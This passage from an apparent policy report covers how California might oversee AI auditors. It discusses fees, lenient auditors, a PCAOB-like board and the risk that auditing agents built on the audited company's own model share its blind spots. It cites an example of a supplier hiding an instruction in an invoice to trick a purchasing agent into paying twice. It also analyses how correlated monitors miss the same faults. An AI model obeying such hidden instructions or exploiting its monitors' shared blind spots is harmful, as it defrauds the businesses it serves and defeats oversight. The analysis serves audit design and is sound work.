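Regulation could make the shortage slightly worse at first. California may set its fees high enough to cover the cost of running the register. If that cost $2 million a year and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $40,000 a year. A big accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small non-profit that does two audits a year might stop offering them. The state could charge smaller auditors less, or pay part of the cost itself.

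Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Neither of the state's new laws on auditors provides money to train them.

### Auditing the auditors

Barring unqualified auditors does not stop the rest from being lenient. In Gujarat, certified pollution auditors often reported false readings until someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and rechecked their work.

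Lenient auditors do the most damage when companies can find them. Suppose 100 companies are breaking a rule. Most auditors would catch 70% of the offenders they audit, but one auditor in five catches only 20%. If companies choose at random, 80 offenders go to the better auditors, who catch 56, and 20 go to the lenient ones, who catch 4, for a total of 60. If offenders look for lenient auditors and half of them end up with one, the total falls to 45. Removing the lenient auditors would raise it to 70, but the regulator first has to identify them.

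The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee auditors, after an accounting scandal led to the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them and inspects their work. Its inspectors visit the biggest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the audit team. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. Most of its money comes from listed companies and brokers, not from auditors.

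Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in several fields, suggested a similar board for AI. The board could accredit auditors, arrange their access to companies and re-examine some of their audits. It could find problems that no complainant would know about, such as an auditor accepting a developer's summary of a test without looking at the results.

In 2023 the accounting board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected, which shows why inspections matter. The rate across all audits was probably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. Still, these were established firms with detailed standards and a regulator that visits regularly. AI auditors in California will have none of these advantages in 2029, except where an established accounting firm does the work.

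An AI board would need the auditor's evidence, which California requires auditors to keep. But Illinois lets a developer restrict an auditor's notes and copies, so inspectors might have to visit the developer to see what the auditor saw. The board would also need agreed standards before it could discipline an auditor for choosing a weak test.

### When the auditor uses the company's own model

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to read records and test controls. METR's investigators, for instance, used one of OpenAI's own models to analyse transcripts of OpenAI's agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) warn in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that such an auditor may miss the same things as the system it is checking. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice to trick a company's purchasing agent into paying twice. An auditing agent built on the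 same model may be tricked too, even if the audit firm is completely independent.

Suppose a purchasing agent handles 1,000 faulty invoices and misses 100 of them, and the auditor's agent also misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about 10 faulty invoices get past both. If they miss the same invoices, all 100 get past both, and the audit catches nothing that the first agent missed. In general, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each agent's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *ρ* at 0.44, about 50 faulty invoices get past both.

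Ghanem and Al-Bander derive that correlation from an earlier study of AI judges, in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In general, *n* equally correlated judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which here is 9 / 4.5, or 2. Adding more judges barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 / *ρ*, or about 2.3. These judges were rating text, though, and AI auditors might do better or worse.

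The paper also estimates what different auditing agents would find among the faults that the company's agent missed:

| Auditing agent | Share of missed faults it would catch |
|---|---|
| Same model family | 10% |
| Different model and vendor | 51% |
| Several vendors' models plus a program with fixed rules | 86% |

These figures depend on assumed values, including that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses come from faults it shares with the company's agent, a share nobody has measured for audits. The table shows how much shared faults could matter and should not be used to predict the result of a real audit. It also leaves out faults that human auditors would find by themselves.

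If the assumptions are roughly right, some common ideas about independence need revising. In the same calculations, an outside firm that uses the company's model family does worse than an in-house team with different models and tamper-proof records. But rules on independence mostly concern money and control. New York City's definition of an independent auditor does not cover the technology the auditor uses, nor does ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. AB 1405 does not cover it either, but the Government Operations Agency can add standards of independence and could require auditors to disclose which models they use.

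That would not necessarily apply to the accountants, who can follow their own profession's rules instead. Those rules may not help much yet. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest British audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

One paper proposes grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, and whether the company could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the overall grade, so an audit by a regulator's appointee would get 0 if the auditor used the company's own model in the same set-up. The overall grade is easy to read, but the paper notes that it can mislead. An audit with a lower overall grade sometimes catches more faults, so a regulator should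 ask for all three grades.

Banning auditors from using a company's model would be too strict. The company may refuse to let sensitive records leave its computers, and that model may be the only one that can read them there. The auditor can still use an ordinary program for some checks, such as matching an invoice to an order or recalculating an impact ratio, and can have people or another vendor's model repeat a sample of the rest.

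A regulator could plant faults in test records to measure how often the company's agent and the auditor's agent miss the same ones. Suppose it plants 200 faults and each agent misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, the regulator would expect both agents to miss about two of the same faults. If they missed the same 14, it would know that the auditor needed a different model for that kind of work.
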